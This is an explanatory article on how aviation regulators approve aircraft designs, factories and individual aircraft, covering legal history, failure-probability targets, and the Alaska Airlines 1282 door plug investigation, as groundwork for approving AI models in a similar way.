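# Aviation's type, production and airworthiness certificates, and whether AI could be approved the same way

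## What are aviation's three approvals, and why are they separate?

Through aircraft certification, a government checks that civil aircraft meet its safety rules before they enter service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this work in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shares it with national authorities in the EU. For an airliner, the regulator gives three separate approvals: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the manufacturing system that will build copies of the design, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft.

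People who work on AI policy have asked whether a regulator could approve AI models in the same three steps. Answering that requires first describing the aviation system precisely, because the three certificates cover different things and rest on different evidence.

### What each certificate covers

The US legal tests are in section 44704 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019). To issue a type certificate, the FAA must find that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the agency's minimum standards. Its examination centres on the type design, which consists of the drawings, specifications, materials, processes and limits that define an aircraft model. Under the FAA's procedural rules, in the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for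 Products and Articles*, the type design also includes any other data needed to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison. It is therefore both what the regulator approves and the standard for judging every later copy. According to the textbook *Airworthiness*, the type design "freezes" the production methods as well as the product's configuration, so any departure from either counts as a change and needs approval.

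The aircraft's designer usually holds the type certificate, although any interested person may apply for one. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates. The holder can transfer a type certificate or license another company to build under it, and it lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. Its purpose is to catch bad design, such as a wing that is too weak or a control system that a single fault can disable. Such a flaw is in every aircraft of the model, however carefully each one is built. A type certificate does not give anyone permission to fly.

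A production certificate concerns the factory. The FAA's *Production Certificates*, a guidance page for applicants, defines it as an approval to manufacture duplicates of a product under an approved type design. Before granting one, the agency audits the applicant's organisation, facilities and quality system, meaning the documented procedures for ensuring that every unit matches the design. The applicant must already hold the type certificate, a licence to use it, or a supplemental type certificate, which is the approval of a major design change. A production certificate has no fixed term, but its holder cannot transfer it. That restriction makes sense because the approval rests on one company's people, premises and procedures, all of which a buyer may change. The certificate is meant to prevent a sound design from being built badly, for instance because a worker used the wrong alloy or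 an inspector missed a badly drilled hole.

An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. The registered owner applies for it, and the FAA must find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and that, after inspection, it is in condition for safe operation. Checking conformity catches a defective aircraft from an otherwise good factory. Checking the aircraft's current condition also catches damage, corrosion and wear, which can arise without any fault by the designer or factory. A standard airworthiness certificate stays in force as long as the owner keeps the aircraft registered and maintains it under the FAA's rules, and it passes with the aircraft to the next owner.

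The production and airworthiness certificates depend on the type certificate, but it does not depend on them. A factory needs an approved design before it can get a production certificate, and inspectors compare each finished aircraft with that same design. An aircraft can therefore match a dangerous design perfectly, and neither later check is likely to reveal the problem, because both use the approved design as their standard.

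### From drawing board to delivery

Suppose a manufacturer plans a new airliner. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the company first briefs the agency on the aircraft and applies for both a type certificate and a production certificate. The FAA then settles the certification basis, which is the list of requirements the design must meet, and the company drafts plans for showing that it meets each one. While the company builds the first aircraft, FAA staff audit the factory and check that the prototypes match the drawings, since testing an aircraft that differs from the drawings would reveal little about the design. To permit test flights, the FAA issues an airworthiness certificate for experimental purposes only. Once the tests are complete and the agency has verified every requirement, it issues the type certificate, followed by the production certificate. A manufacturer with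 only a type certificate may build aircraft for up to six months, but FAA inspectors must examine each one themselves, and the agency warns applicants that it may not have the staff to do so promptly. Each airliner needs its own airworthiness certificate before it enters service, so an order for a hundred aircraft involves one type certificate, one production certificate and a hundred airworthiness certificates.

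### How one licence became three

At first, only the approval for the individual aircraft was compulsory. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 directed the Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness, and the first regulations followed on December 31 of that year. According to an FAA history of the agency's origins, the regulations required owners to license any aircraft that flew in interstate or foreign commerce and to mark it with an identification number.

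The same regulations introduced the type certificate as an option for companies that built airplanes in quantity. *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*, a short official history, explains that a manufacturer without one had to put every aircraft through the analysis and tests that a certificated model underwent once. The first certificate went to the Buhl Airster CA-3, a three-seat open biplane, on March 29, 1927, two months after the company applied. Buhl built only a few, so the certificate cannot have saved it much work, but the Commerce Department issued twenty more type certificates by the end of the year.

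Design approval became separate so that manufacturers and a thinly staffed government would not have to repeat the same engineering work. The 1926 procedure relied partly on manufacturers to confirm that the aircraft they went on to build matched the approved design. Every quarter, the manufacturer swore an affidavit stating how many aircraft it had built and that none departed from the approved type.

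A separate production certificate seems to have appeared in the following decade. The Bureau of Air Commerce's *Civil Air Regulations* (1937), in force from November 1937, refer to all three certificates by name. The Bureau of Air Commerce's *Civil Air Regulations* (1939), which print the rules as they stood in May 1938, define each one. Under these rules, if a manufacturer held only a type certificate, government inspectors could check the workmanship, assembly and flight characteristics of every aircraft it built. If it had also shown that it had the facilities and qualified staff to make exact copies, its aircraft faced only the inspections that its production certificate required. The Civil Aeronautics Administration's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 02* (1945) explains that once the agency had approved a factory, detailed government inspection of each part during fabrication would "not normally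 be necessary", and agency staff would spot-check the company's own inspectors instead.

Besides saving labour, separate certificates let the government respond to a problem at the right level. Under the rules of the late 1930s, damage to an aircraft invalidated its airworthiness certificate until a mechanic had repaired it and an inspector had rated it again, but the repair did not affect the type certificate. If aircraft performed unsafely in service, the government could suspend the type certificate or the production certificate. With a single combined approval, a regulator that found sloppy work in one plant would have had trouble acting against the plant without also acting against the design.

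The airworthiness certificate was the last of the three to take its modern form. It had belonged to the aircraft's owner, lasted a year at most and ended when the aircraft was sold. The *Amendment of the Civil Air Regulations* (1939), which the Civil Aeronautics Authority adopted that November, tied the certificate to the aircraft and let it continue indefinitely, as long as an inspector endorsed it, usually once a year.

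By then the U.S. Congress had put all three certificates into statute, in consecutive paragraphs of section 603 of the *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938). Today's section 44704 comes from that text, by way of the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 and a recodification in 1994, and the tests have hardly changed. In 1994 the revisers shortened the 1938 requirement of "proper design, material, specification, construction, and performance" to "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" to cut unnecessary words.

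The 1938 Act also contains an early form of delegation, the practice of authorising people at the manufacturer to make findings on the regulator's behalf. Congress allowed the regulator to accept reports from qualified private persons in place of its own officers' reports, at that point for the inspection, servicing and overhaul of aircraft.

### The international and European versions

Airliners cross borders, so states also needed a reason to trust one another's certificates. The Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed in Chicago in 1944, provides one. Every aircraft in international navigation must carry a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registers it, and other states must recognise that certificate if the requirements behind it meet the convention's minimum standards. Those standards are in Annex 8, which covers type certification and production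 as well as individual aircraft. Annex 8 makes the state of design responsible for the type, the state of manufacture for production, and the state of registry for the aircraft in service. If one country designs a jet, another assembles it and a third registers it, the responsibility falls to three different authorities, which would be hard to arrange with a single approval.

The EU has the same three approvals under partly different names. EASA issues the type certificate, and a production organisation approval is the equivalent of the American production certificate. National authorities issue a certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft on their registers. A separate airworthiness review certificate, normally valid for one year, confirms that the aircraft is still airworthy.

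The main difference between the European and American systems is a fourth approval, which covers the company that designs the aircraft. A company that wants an EU type certificate for an airliner must generally hold a design organisation approval. To grant one, EASA makes a formal finding about the firm's competence, based on its engineers, its procedures and its arrangements for checking its own design work independently. The FAA has no equivalent certificate, and only evaluates the design and supervises the people to whom it delegates findings. Congress authorised design organization certificates in 2003 and extended them to production in 2012, but CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* to section 44704 record that a law of December 2020 removed the provision.

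### The AI terms

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large models that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. A training plan, or recipe, specifies the model's architecture (the structure of its neural network), the data, the amount of computation, the stages of training and the reward signals that mark which outputs count as good. A training run carries out that plan once and can take months for a large model.

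The training run produces a set of weights. These are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that start out more or less random. The training software adjusts them in small steps to improve the model's outputs. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model. During the run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They can resume from a checkpoint after a hardware failure, compare several, or release one other than the last.

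A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of it, and this stage has traditionally used most of the computation. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model behaves, such as whether it follows instructions and which requests it refuses. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning during post-training, but a customer or a stranger with access to the weights can also fine-tune a model long after its release.

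People almost always use a model's weights as part of a deployment configuration, which also includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), tools such as web search, safeguards, the serving software and the permitted uses. One set of weights can be used in many configurations.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. For a standard language model, a common estimate is

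training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is somewhat below the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act, as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and places extra duties on its developer. Models at or near the highest capability of their time go by the name of frontier models.

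## How does a regulator approve an aircraft design?

The rules for approving a design are in part 21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The FAA's instructions to its staff are in Order 8110.4C, *Type Certification* (2023), which dates from 2005 and has had seven sets of changes.

### The certification basis

Under section 21.15, a company can apply with only a form, a three-view drawing of the aircraft and whatever basic data it has. Section 21.17, *Designation of applicable regulations* in the eCFR, requires the design to meet the rules in force on the application date, plus any special conditions the FAA adds. Fixing this certification basis early lets engineers commit to a wing or cabin layout without worrying that a new rule will force them to redesign it.

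An application for an airliner, and with it the freeze on the rules, lasts five years unless the FAA agrees at the outset that the project needs longer. A company that overruns can apply again under current rules or ask for an extension. With an extension, it picks a new reference date no more than five years before the certificate is issued, so a design that takes seven years must meet the rules in force on a date at least two years after the original application. The company may also choose to meet a newer amendment, but to prevent it from picking only the convenient parts, it must then meet any other amendment that the FAA finds directly related.

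The standing requirements for airliners, which the FAA calls transport category airplanes, are in part 25 of the eCFR, *Airworthiness Standards*. Many are specific enough that a design plainly passes or fails. Under section 25.111, if an engine fails during takeoff, a twin-engine airliner must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent (12 metres of height for every kilometre forward) once it is 400 feet above the takeoff surface. The minimum for four-engine aircraft is 1.7 percent. Section 25.803 requires the manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats to show that a full load of passengers and crew can reach the ground within 90 seconds under simulated emergency conditions. Both rules set a measurable result and let the company decide how to achieve it, such as how to shape the wing or where to put the doors.

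### Special conditions for novel designs

Regulators wrote the standing rules with particular kinds of aircraft in mind. If a novel or unusual feature makes those rules inadequate, section 21.16 requires the FAA to write special conditions for that one product. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The FAA writes them through a public process in which other manufacturers can comment on a draft.

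The Airbus A380 needed many special conditions. The FAA described it as an all-new, four-engine jet with a full double-deck cabin, 555 passengers in a typical layout and a maximum takeoff weight of 1.235 million pounds. The aircraft's European data sheet (EASA, 2023) lists 50 special conditions. Thirty-eight cover novel or unusual features, such as stairs between the decks, landing gear with more legs than usual, and flight controls that keep the pilot from exceeding safe limits. Nine of the 50 are optional, including one for installing a shower, and several date from after the aircraft entered service.

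A regulator writing a requirement for something new may also have to invent a way to measure whether the design meets it. Part 25 had no standard for how a second full-length deck should behave in a crash. According to FlightGlobal's *Regulators impose requirements aimed at ensuring double-deck giant's crashworthiness matches existing airliners*, the FAA proposed a new reference point, the "limit of reasonable survivability", for comparing passengers' chances of surviving a crash in an A380 with those in other airliners. The A380 had to do at least as well. Airbus treated the proposal as routine, and the FAA published its final crashworthiness requirement in *Special Conditions* (2006).

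People can disagree about what counts as novel. One of the A380's special conditions called for better visibility at the emergency exits, in line with an amendment to part 25 that was not in the aircraft's certification basis. Boeing objected that the exits had no novel feature and that the FAA was using a special condition to apply a newer rule. The FAA answered that the full upper deck was novel because passengers would leave from both decks on slides that deploy close together. Boeing's objection had some merit, because novelty is the only ground that section 21.16 gives the FAA. The European rules behind the A380's data sheet also allowed special conditions for unconventional uses and for dangers found on other aircraft. Nine of the 50 special conditions were imposed for that last reason, including one on fuel tank safety.

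Some special conditions later become general rules. One of the A380's special conditions, on the interaction of systems and structures, covers how a failed system can change the loads on the airframe. EASA added criteria for this to its general standards in December 2005. The FAA did the same in its 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*, which it expects to reduce the number of special conditions. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that the agency also plans a wider revision of its transport standards with the same aim.

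### Agreeing on the evidence

A means of compliance is the method an applicant uses to show that a design meets a requirement. The FAA publishes acceptable methods in documents called advisory circulars. Applicants can instead propose their own methods, which the agency then evaluates.

For each regulation, the company drafts a certification plan stating which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use. The FAA checks that the proposed methods are technically sound and sets acceptance criteria before the work begins. Early agreement saves money, because tests such as breaking a full-size wing are expensive to repeat. Testing remains central, as Alp notes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, but companies can also rely on analysis, inspection, a system's architecture or earlier findings of compliance. For the climb requirement, for example, pilots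 fly the aircraft with an engine shut down, and engineers then calculate its performance at other weights, temperatures and altitudes.

Under section 21.21, the FAA may also approve a design that does not strictly meet a rule if other factors provide an equivalent level of safety. The A380's European data sheet lists 33 findings of this kind. One concerns using computer simulation and similarity to other hardware to show that equipment with fast-spinning rotors would contain the fragments if a rotor broke. An exemption goes further by excusing the design from a requirement altogether, and EASA granted none for the A380.

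### The one-in-a-billion target

Section 25.1309 sets a standard of roughly no more than one failure in a billion flight hours for the worst failures of an airliner's systems, such as its electrical power, hydraulics and flight-control computers. A test crew can measure a climb gradient in an afternoon, but it cannot measure a failure rate this low, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

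The rule requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft, such as loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults caused it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular for this rule, defines terms such as "extremely improbable" numerically, with lower probability limits for more severe effects.

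| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

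Regulators reached the bottom figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, by a rough calculation. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes occurred about once per million flight hours, and systems accounted for about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, and they assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions. They gave each one a hundredth of the total. The 10⁻⁹ target therefore applies to each condition separately, and the target for the whole aircraft is looser. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 60,000 hours each accumulates 60 million hours, so a condition exactly at the limit has about a 6 percent chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

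No single component is anywhere near that reliable, so designers use backups. Suppose an aircraft has two flight-control channels, either of which is enough to fly it, and that losing both would be catastrophic. Each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both during a one-hour flight is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is ten times better than the target. Longer flights use up the margin. Over ten hours, each channel has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing, so the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁸ per flight, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is right at the limit.

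The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables both channels, such as the loss of a power supply that they share or a leak that floods the bay where both are installed. For the one-hour flight, the chance of losing both becomes

10⁻¹⁰ + (0.01 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 10⁻⁷.

That is a thousand times the first answer and a hundred times the limit, even though each channel is as reliable as before. To get back under 10⁻⁹, the company would have to show that shared causes account for fewer than about one in 10,000 failures, which is hard to do from test data.

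Under the FAA's circular, a set of failures counts as a single failure unless the applicant shows they are independent. Designers must assume that any single failure will happen, however unlikely it seems, and ensure that the result is not catastrophic. The agency makes narrow exceptions, for instance when the supposed failure is too physically implausible. To meet this rule, designers keep redundant systems physically apart and look for anything that could damage more than one at once.

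Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. If the second channel is a standby that crews rarely use, it may have failed weeks before the first one does. Until the 2024 rule, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft with a hidden fault that could combine with one more failure to cause a catastrophe. Applicants must now eliminate such faults where practical and limit how long the rest can persist. In the circular's example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden fault is already present, the remaining component may fail no more than about once in a million flight hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The channels in the example above fail ten times as often, so the chance that the hidden fault is present could be no more than 1 in 10,000. To keep it that low, mechanics or an automatic test would have to check the standby about every ten flight hours.

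The FAA's circular treats probability calculations as a supplement to engineering judgement, not a substitute for it, and applicants must justify their assumptions and data. The agency also considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of mistakes by pilots or mechanics. If the crew can recognise a failure and respond without excessive workload, the analysis may assume that they will. This assumption proved important in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Design mistakes, including software errors, do not occur at random like failures of worn parts, so regulators control them by requiring a rigorous development process.

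### Building and flying the prototype

US aviation law does not require approval to design an airliner or build a prototype. Section 21.6, in the eCFR, restricts the manufacture of new aircraft "based on a type certificate", and a prototype's design does not have one yet. A company can build the aircraft first and apply for a certificate later, but it may then have to redesign the aircraft.

To fly the prototype, the applicant first needs an experimental airworthiness certificate. The FAA issues these for particular purposes, including research and development and showing compliance with the regulations. The applicant states what the flights are for, how many it expects to make and where. The FAA issues the certificate without finding that the design meets part 25, and protects the public mainly by limiting who is exposed to the aircraft. The operator generally may not carry passengers or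 cargo for pay and may fly only for the stated purpose. The aircraft must also stay inside an assigned test area until the operator has shown that it is controllable throughout its normal range of speeds and manoeuvres and has no hazardous characteristics.

Section 21.33 of the eCFR, *Inspection and tests*, requires the applicant to check the prototype and any test parts against the proposed type design before official tests. Materials must meet their specifications, parts must match the drawings, and manufacturing and assembly must have followed the specified processes. The applicant then gives the FAA a signed statement of conformity for each item, and FAA staff or their delegates carry out conformity inspections. Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, nobody may change the item between the applicant's check and the test. Without that rule, a company could test a reinforced bracket and then sell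 aircraft with the original one.

Before the flight tests that count towards approval, section 21.35 requires the company to show that the structure meets the requirements, complete the necessary ground tests, and send the FAA a report on its own test flights. For an airliner, the company's test pilot signs that report. The FAA then issues a Type Inspection Authorization, which allows its inspectors and pilots to begin the official programme. The test crew must have parachutes and a way out of the aircraft. If the company's pilot is unable or unwilling to make a required flight, testing stops until the company has corrected the problem.

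Some of these flights check particular requirements, such as the climb gradient. Others check whether the whole aircraft and its equipment work reliably. The reliability flights must total at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that is new to certified aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests*, a rule derived from EU law, sets the same minimums. This much flying is good for exposing frequent faults and awkward interactions between systems, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence on very rare failures. If a particular failure never occurs in 300 hours, the tests alone show, with 95 percent confidence, only that it happens less than about once in 100 hours. Evidence that a failure is as rare as one in a billion has to come from the design's architecture and engineers' knowledge of its components.

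A manufacturer can also apply for a limited approval, called a provisional type certificate, before testing is complete. It lasts 12 or 24 months, depending on its class. For the 12-month class in the airliner category, the company must already hold a US type certificate for another transport aircraft, the official flight tests must be under way, and a prototype must have flown for at least 100 hours. The FAA must find no feature that would make the aircraft unsafe within its operating limits.

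### Findings and the certificate

The company must show that it has complied with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and certify its compliance. The FAA, or a person it has delegated the task to, examines the evidence and makes a finding of compliance. A finding can cover a single component or the whole aircraft.

Even if a design meets every item on the certification basis, Section 21.21 also requires the FAA to find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The agency can therefore refuse a design because of a danger that no rule covers, provided that someone notices it. If the design meets both requirements, the applicant is legally entitled to the certificate.

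By regulation, a type certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, the requirements with which the FAA has recorded compliance, and a data sheet that summarises the approval. The A380's European data sheet runs to 19 pages. It names the approved engine models and fuels, limits full takeoff thrust to five minutes, or ten if an engine has failed, and lists 15 weight variants with maximum takeoff masses from 480 to 575 tonnes. The approval covers the aircraft only within those limits, so an airline that loaded an A380 beyond its listed mass would be flying it outside the conditions the regulator had examined.

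### How long it takes

According to the FAA, certifying a new type can take five to nine years, and an amended certificate for a derivative typically takes three to five. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX, a derivative, in January 2012, and the FAA finished in March 2017. The A380 was an entirely new aircraft but took slightly less time in Europe, from application on December 20, 2001 to certification on December 12, 2006. The version with engines from a second manufacturer was certified a year later.

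## How are the factory and each finished aircraft approved?

Passengers fly in copies of the tested prototypes, and the FAA controls those copies through the production and airworthiness certificates. Since 2019 it has used both to deal with problems at Boeing. Investigators of a January 2024 accident traced almost day by day how a badly assembled aircraft left the factory with its paperwork in order.

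### The quality system

Section 21.137 in the eCFR lists fifteen sets of procedures that a manufacturer's quality system must include.

| Purpose | Required procedures |
|---|---|
| Working from correct information | Design data control; document control |
| Parts from other companies | Supplier control |
| Building and checking | Manufacturing process control; inspecting and testing; calibration of measuring equipment; records of inspection and test status |
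| Defects found in the factory | Control of nonconforming parts; corrective and preventive actions |
| Upkeep of parts and of the system | Handling and storage; control of quality records; internal audits |
| Defects found after release | In-service feedback; quality escapes |
| Paperwork for engines, propellers and parts, if the company issues it | Authorised release documents |

The type design already specifies how tight a bolt must be, so Section 21.137 does not. Under that section, the company has to show that the mechanic will have the current drawing and a calibrated wrench, that someone will check the bolt if the design calls for it, and that the check will be recorded.

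If an inspector finds a part that does not match the design, the company must document it, keep it apart from good parts, have an authorised person decide what happens to it, and look for the cause. A defect that gets past these checks is called a quality escape. If the type certificate holder determines that an escaped defect could cause a listed dangerous event, such as a fire or a flight-control malfunction, it must tell the FAA within 24 hours.

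The company describes its system in a quality manual, which the FAA must approve, and names one accountable manager with authority over all production. An April 2024 rule also requires a safety management system, a company-wide process for identifying hazards, reducing them and checking that the fixes work. Boeing has until 2027 to comply.

Suppliers do a large part of the work on an airliner. Spirit AeroSystems built the fuselages for Boeing's 737 in Wichita, Kansas, with some parts from its own plant in Malaysia and some riveting by a smaller firm. Boeing's production certificate extends to all of them, because Boeing must ensure that whatever a supplier provides meets its requirements. FAA inspectors therefore audited Boeing at Spirit's plants, carrying out 16 supplier control audits there in the year to September 2023. These details come from *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door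 Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report on the 2024 accident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator.

### The audit and what follows it

If the FAA finds problems when it audits an applicant, it lists the required corrections in writing and does further audits if necessary. The FAA issues a production limitation record along with the production certificate. The record lists the type certificate number and model of every product the company may build, but does not limit how many of each it may build.

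The holder needs the FAA's approval before it moves its manufacturing, and it must immediately report any change that may affect whether its products conform. The agency may inspect the factory, its suppliers and their products.

To keep monitoring production sites, the FAA gives each one a risk level that sets the minimum number and type of audits for the year. All three of Boeing's main airliner sites were in the highest-risk group in 2023, and their size and reliance on suppliers would have put them there regardless of their record. At the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, inspectors completed 76 audits from October 2022 to September 2023, including 53 of particular products and one of the whole quality system. They recorded 68 alleged violations, about half in the control of manufacturing processes.

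The FAA had five inspectors assigned to 737 production at the time, and the factory was building roughly 30 to 38 aircraft a month. Five inspectors can only sample that much work, so the FAA depends on its planners to choose a useful sample and on the company's own inspectors to examine the rest.

### What a production certificate buys

A company that has only a type certificate must flight-test each airliner it finishes under an FAA-approved procedure, and sign a statement that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in a condition for safe operation. The FAA must then inspect the aircraft and reach the same two conclusions itself before it issues an airworthiness certificate.

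The second company has a production certificate, which entitles it to an airworthiness certificate for its aircraft "without further showing". The FAA may still inspect the aircraft but does not have to. The company's own duties barely change, since it must flight-test every aircraft and remains responsible for each one's conformity.

The regulator accepts evidence about the factory instead of gathering its own evidence about each aircraft. This saves government labour, and inspections during assembly can reach places that nobody will see once the insulation and interior panels are in. But the evidence is only as good as the factory's adherence to its procedures, and if workers skip one, the finished aircraft may look the same as any other.

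The FAA can let people at the manufacturer make the final checks and issue airworthiness certificates on its behalf. This delegation is separate from the production certificate, so the FAA can withdraw it while leaving the production certificate in place. Boeing, for example, lost the delegated authority for two of its models but went on building both.

### The two findings for each aircraft

Section 21.183 requires an aircraft to conform to its approved design and to be in a condition for safe operation, and an aircraft can meet either requirement without the other. An aircraft with an unapproved alloy in one bracket may fly safely for years, but it does not conform. An aircraft that matches its drawings may be unsafe because a mechanic left a tool where it can jam a control cable.

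The evidence depends on where the aircraft comes from. For an imported aircraft, the country of manufacture certifies both points to the FAA, which also makes its own findings. For a used aircraft, the applicant must show that it conforms to an approved design and complies with any airworthiness directives, which are binding FAA orders to correct an unsafe condition. A mechanic, repair station or other qualified party must have inspected the aircraft, and the FAA must then inspect it too. These requirements apply even if the original factory had a production certificate, presumably because that certificate doesn't cover what has happened to the aircraft since it was built.

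A standard certificate stays valid only with proper maintenance, so a bad repair can undermine it without any action by the FAA. The rule on duration does not mention factory defects, so the FAA has to learn of a hidden defect and act on it, for instance with an airworthiness directive. The rule for light-sport aircraft is stricter on this point, because their certificates last only as long as the aircraft has no unsafe condition.

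### Boeing loses its authority to issue certificates

The FAA took full control of airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). It acted after the second of two fatal crashes later blamed on a new software system.

The type certificate was the approval that had failed. The software was part of the approved design, so final inspection by Boeing or the government could not have exposed the flaw. When the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates, it gained control over which new aircraft entered service.

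In 2022 the agency also ended Boeing's authority to issue certificates for the 787. This time the reason was production quality, according to Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*. The failure was therefore in the factory, which the production certificate covers. Inspecting each aircraft could also help, at least where a defect was still accessible at the end of the line or showed up in the records.

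Suspending the production certificate would have been far more drastic. A manufacturer can build under a type certificate alone for only six months, so the maker of an established model would have trouble continuing without a production certificate. Taking back the final signature let the FAA look at every aircraft while the factory kept running.

### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the left side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282. The aircraft was a 737-9 MAX that the airline had received about three months earlier. The panel, a door plug that filled an opening in the fuselage, left a hole about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high beside row 26. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. The pilots returned to Portland and landed safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

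Twelve fittings on the plug sit just inside matching pads on the fuselage frame, so the plug cannot move outward unless it first slides up far enough to clear them. Four bolts stop it from sliding up. Boeing's engineers calculated that either of the two lower bolts alone would have held the plug down, and that the two upper bolts together would have kept it from rising far enough to clear the pads. This redundancy protected well against a lost or broken bolt, but much less against a single job in which somebody removed all four bolts and nobody put them back.

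The NTSB concluded that this had happened at Boeing's factory in Renton. Marks around the upper bolt holes indicated that hardware had once been installed there, and none of the holes had the damage that a bolt would have caused as the plug tore loose. Vibration and flexing in normal flight then moved the plug upward by fractions of an inch until it came free.

Spirit had bolted the plug closed in July 2023, and the fuselage reached Renton on August 31. The next day Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug and opened a record of the defect, as the quality system required. On September 6 a contract mechanic for Spirit recorded the rivets as replaced, but Boeing's quality inspectors found that they had only been painted over. Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. Two days later Spirit proposed to accept the rivets as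 they were, and Boeing refused.

Up to this point the system had worked. It had caught a small defect, then a false record of the repair, then an attempt to leave the defect in place. But to replace the rivets, workers had to open the plug, which meant undoing an installation that inspectors had already accepted.

Boeing's procedures required a removal record for such work. The record cancels the earlier acceptance, lists the steps for restoring the installation and specifies who must sign for them, including a quality inspector. Someone wrote in the factory's message log on September 17 that any removal would need such a record first. The plug had been opened by the following morning, and no removal record for the job has been found.

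The mechanics replaced the rivets, and somebody closed the plug on the evening of September 19, when none of the workers allowed to do so were on duty. A photograph that employees shared at about 6:39 p.m. shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible bolt holes. On September 20, when interior panels already covered the plug, a quality inspector gave the final signature for the inspection that had first found the problem with the rivets. She later told investigators that she had verified the signatures for the repair but had not looked at the airplane. The NTSB never established who had opened or closed the plug.

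### Why nobody made the record

The investigators focused on why such a mistake was likely. Boeing's instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long, linked to further instructions, and listed more cases that didn't need a removal record than cases that did. Boeing had substantively revised it 11 times in ten years. One executive said the company tended to respond to violations by adding text, which made the instruction steadily harder to use.

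Opening a door plug was also rare. Renton had records of plugs being removed from only six aircraft from the start of 2022 until the accident aircraft was in production. One member of the 24-person door team, a veteran of about 25 years, usually did the job, but he was on leave on both days. The team had no list of tasks to master and kept no training records, so a newer worker would see a plug opened only by chance.

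The workforce had changed as well. Boeing cut 737 production after the MAX crashes and again during the pandemic, and in 2022 it began hiring quickly to raise output. Many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25 and 30 percent over a decade. Boeing did not formally assess the risks of these changes.

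The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal process consistently. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. The removal instruction had come up in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023, and the FAA had accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions. None of the 68 violations in the last year of audits mentioned the instruction, although inspectors knew of its history. The FAA also routinely destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year pattern hard to see. The NTSB's press release, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), quotes the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

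The main failure was therefore in the production approval. The day after the accident, the FAA prohibited 737-9s from flying until their operators had inspected the plugs. The order affected 171 aircraft. Every one inspected had its bolts, whereas a flaw in the type design would have been present in all of them.

The original plug was secure when properly installed, but its design made an incomplete installation easy to miss. To make that mistake easier to notice, Boeing and Spirit have since developed extra retaining devices that must be engaged before the interior panels will fit. They also put the bolts on lanyards, so that a removed bolt hangs in plain view. Boeing planned to introduce the changes on new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified them.

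### Could a final inspection have caught it?

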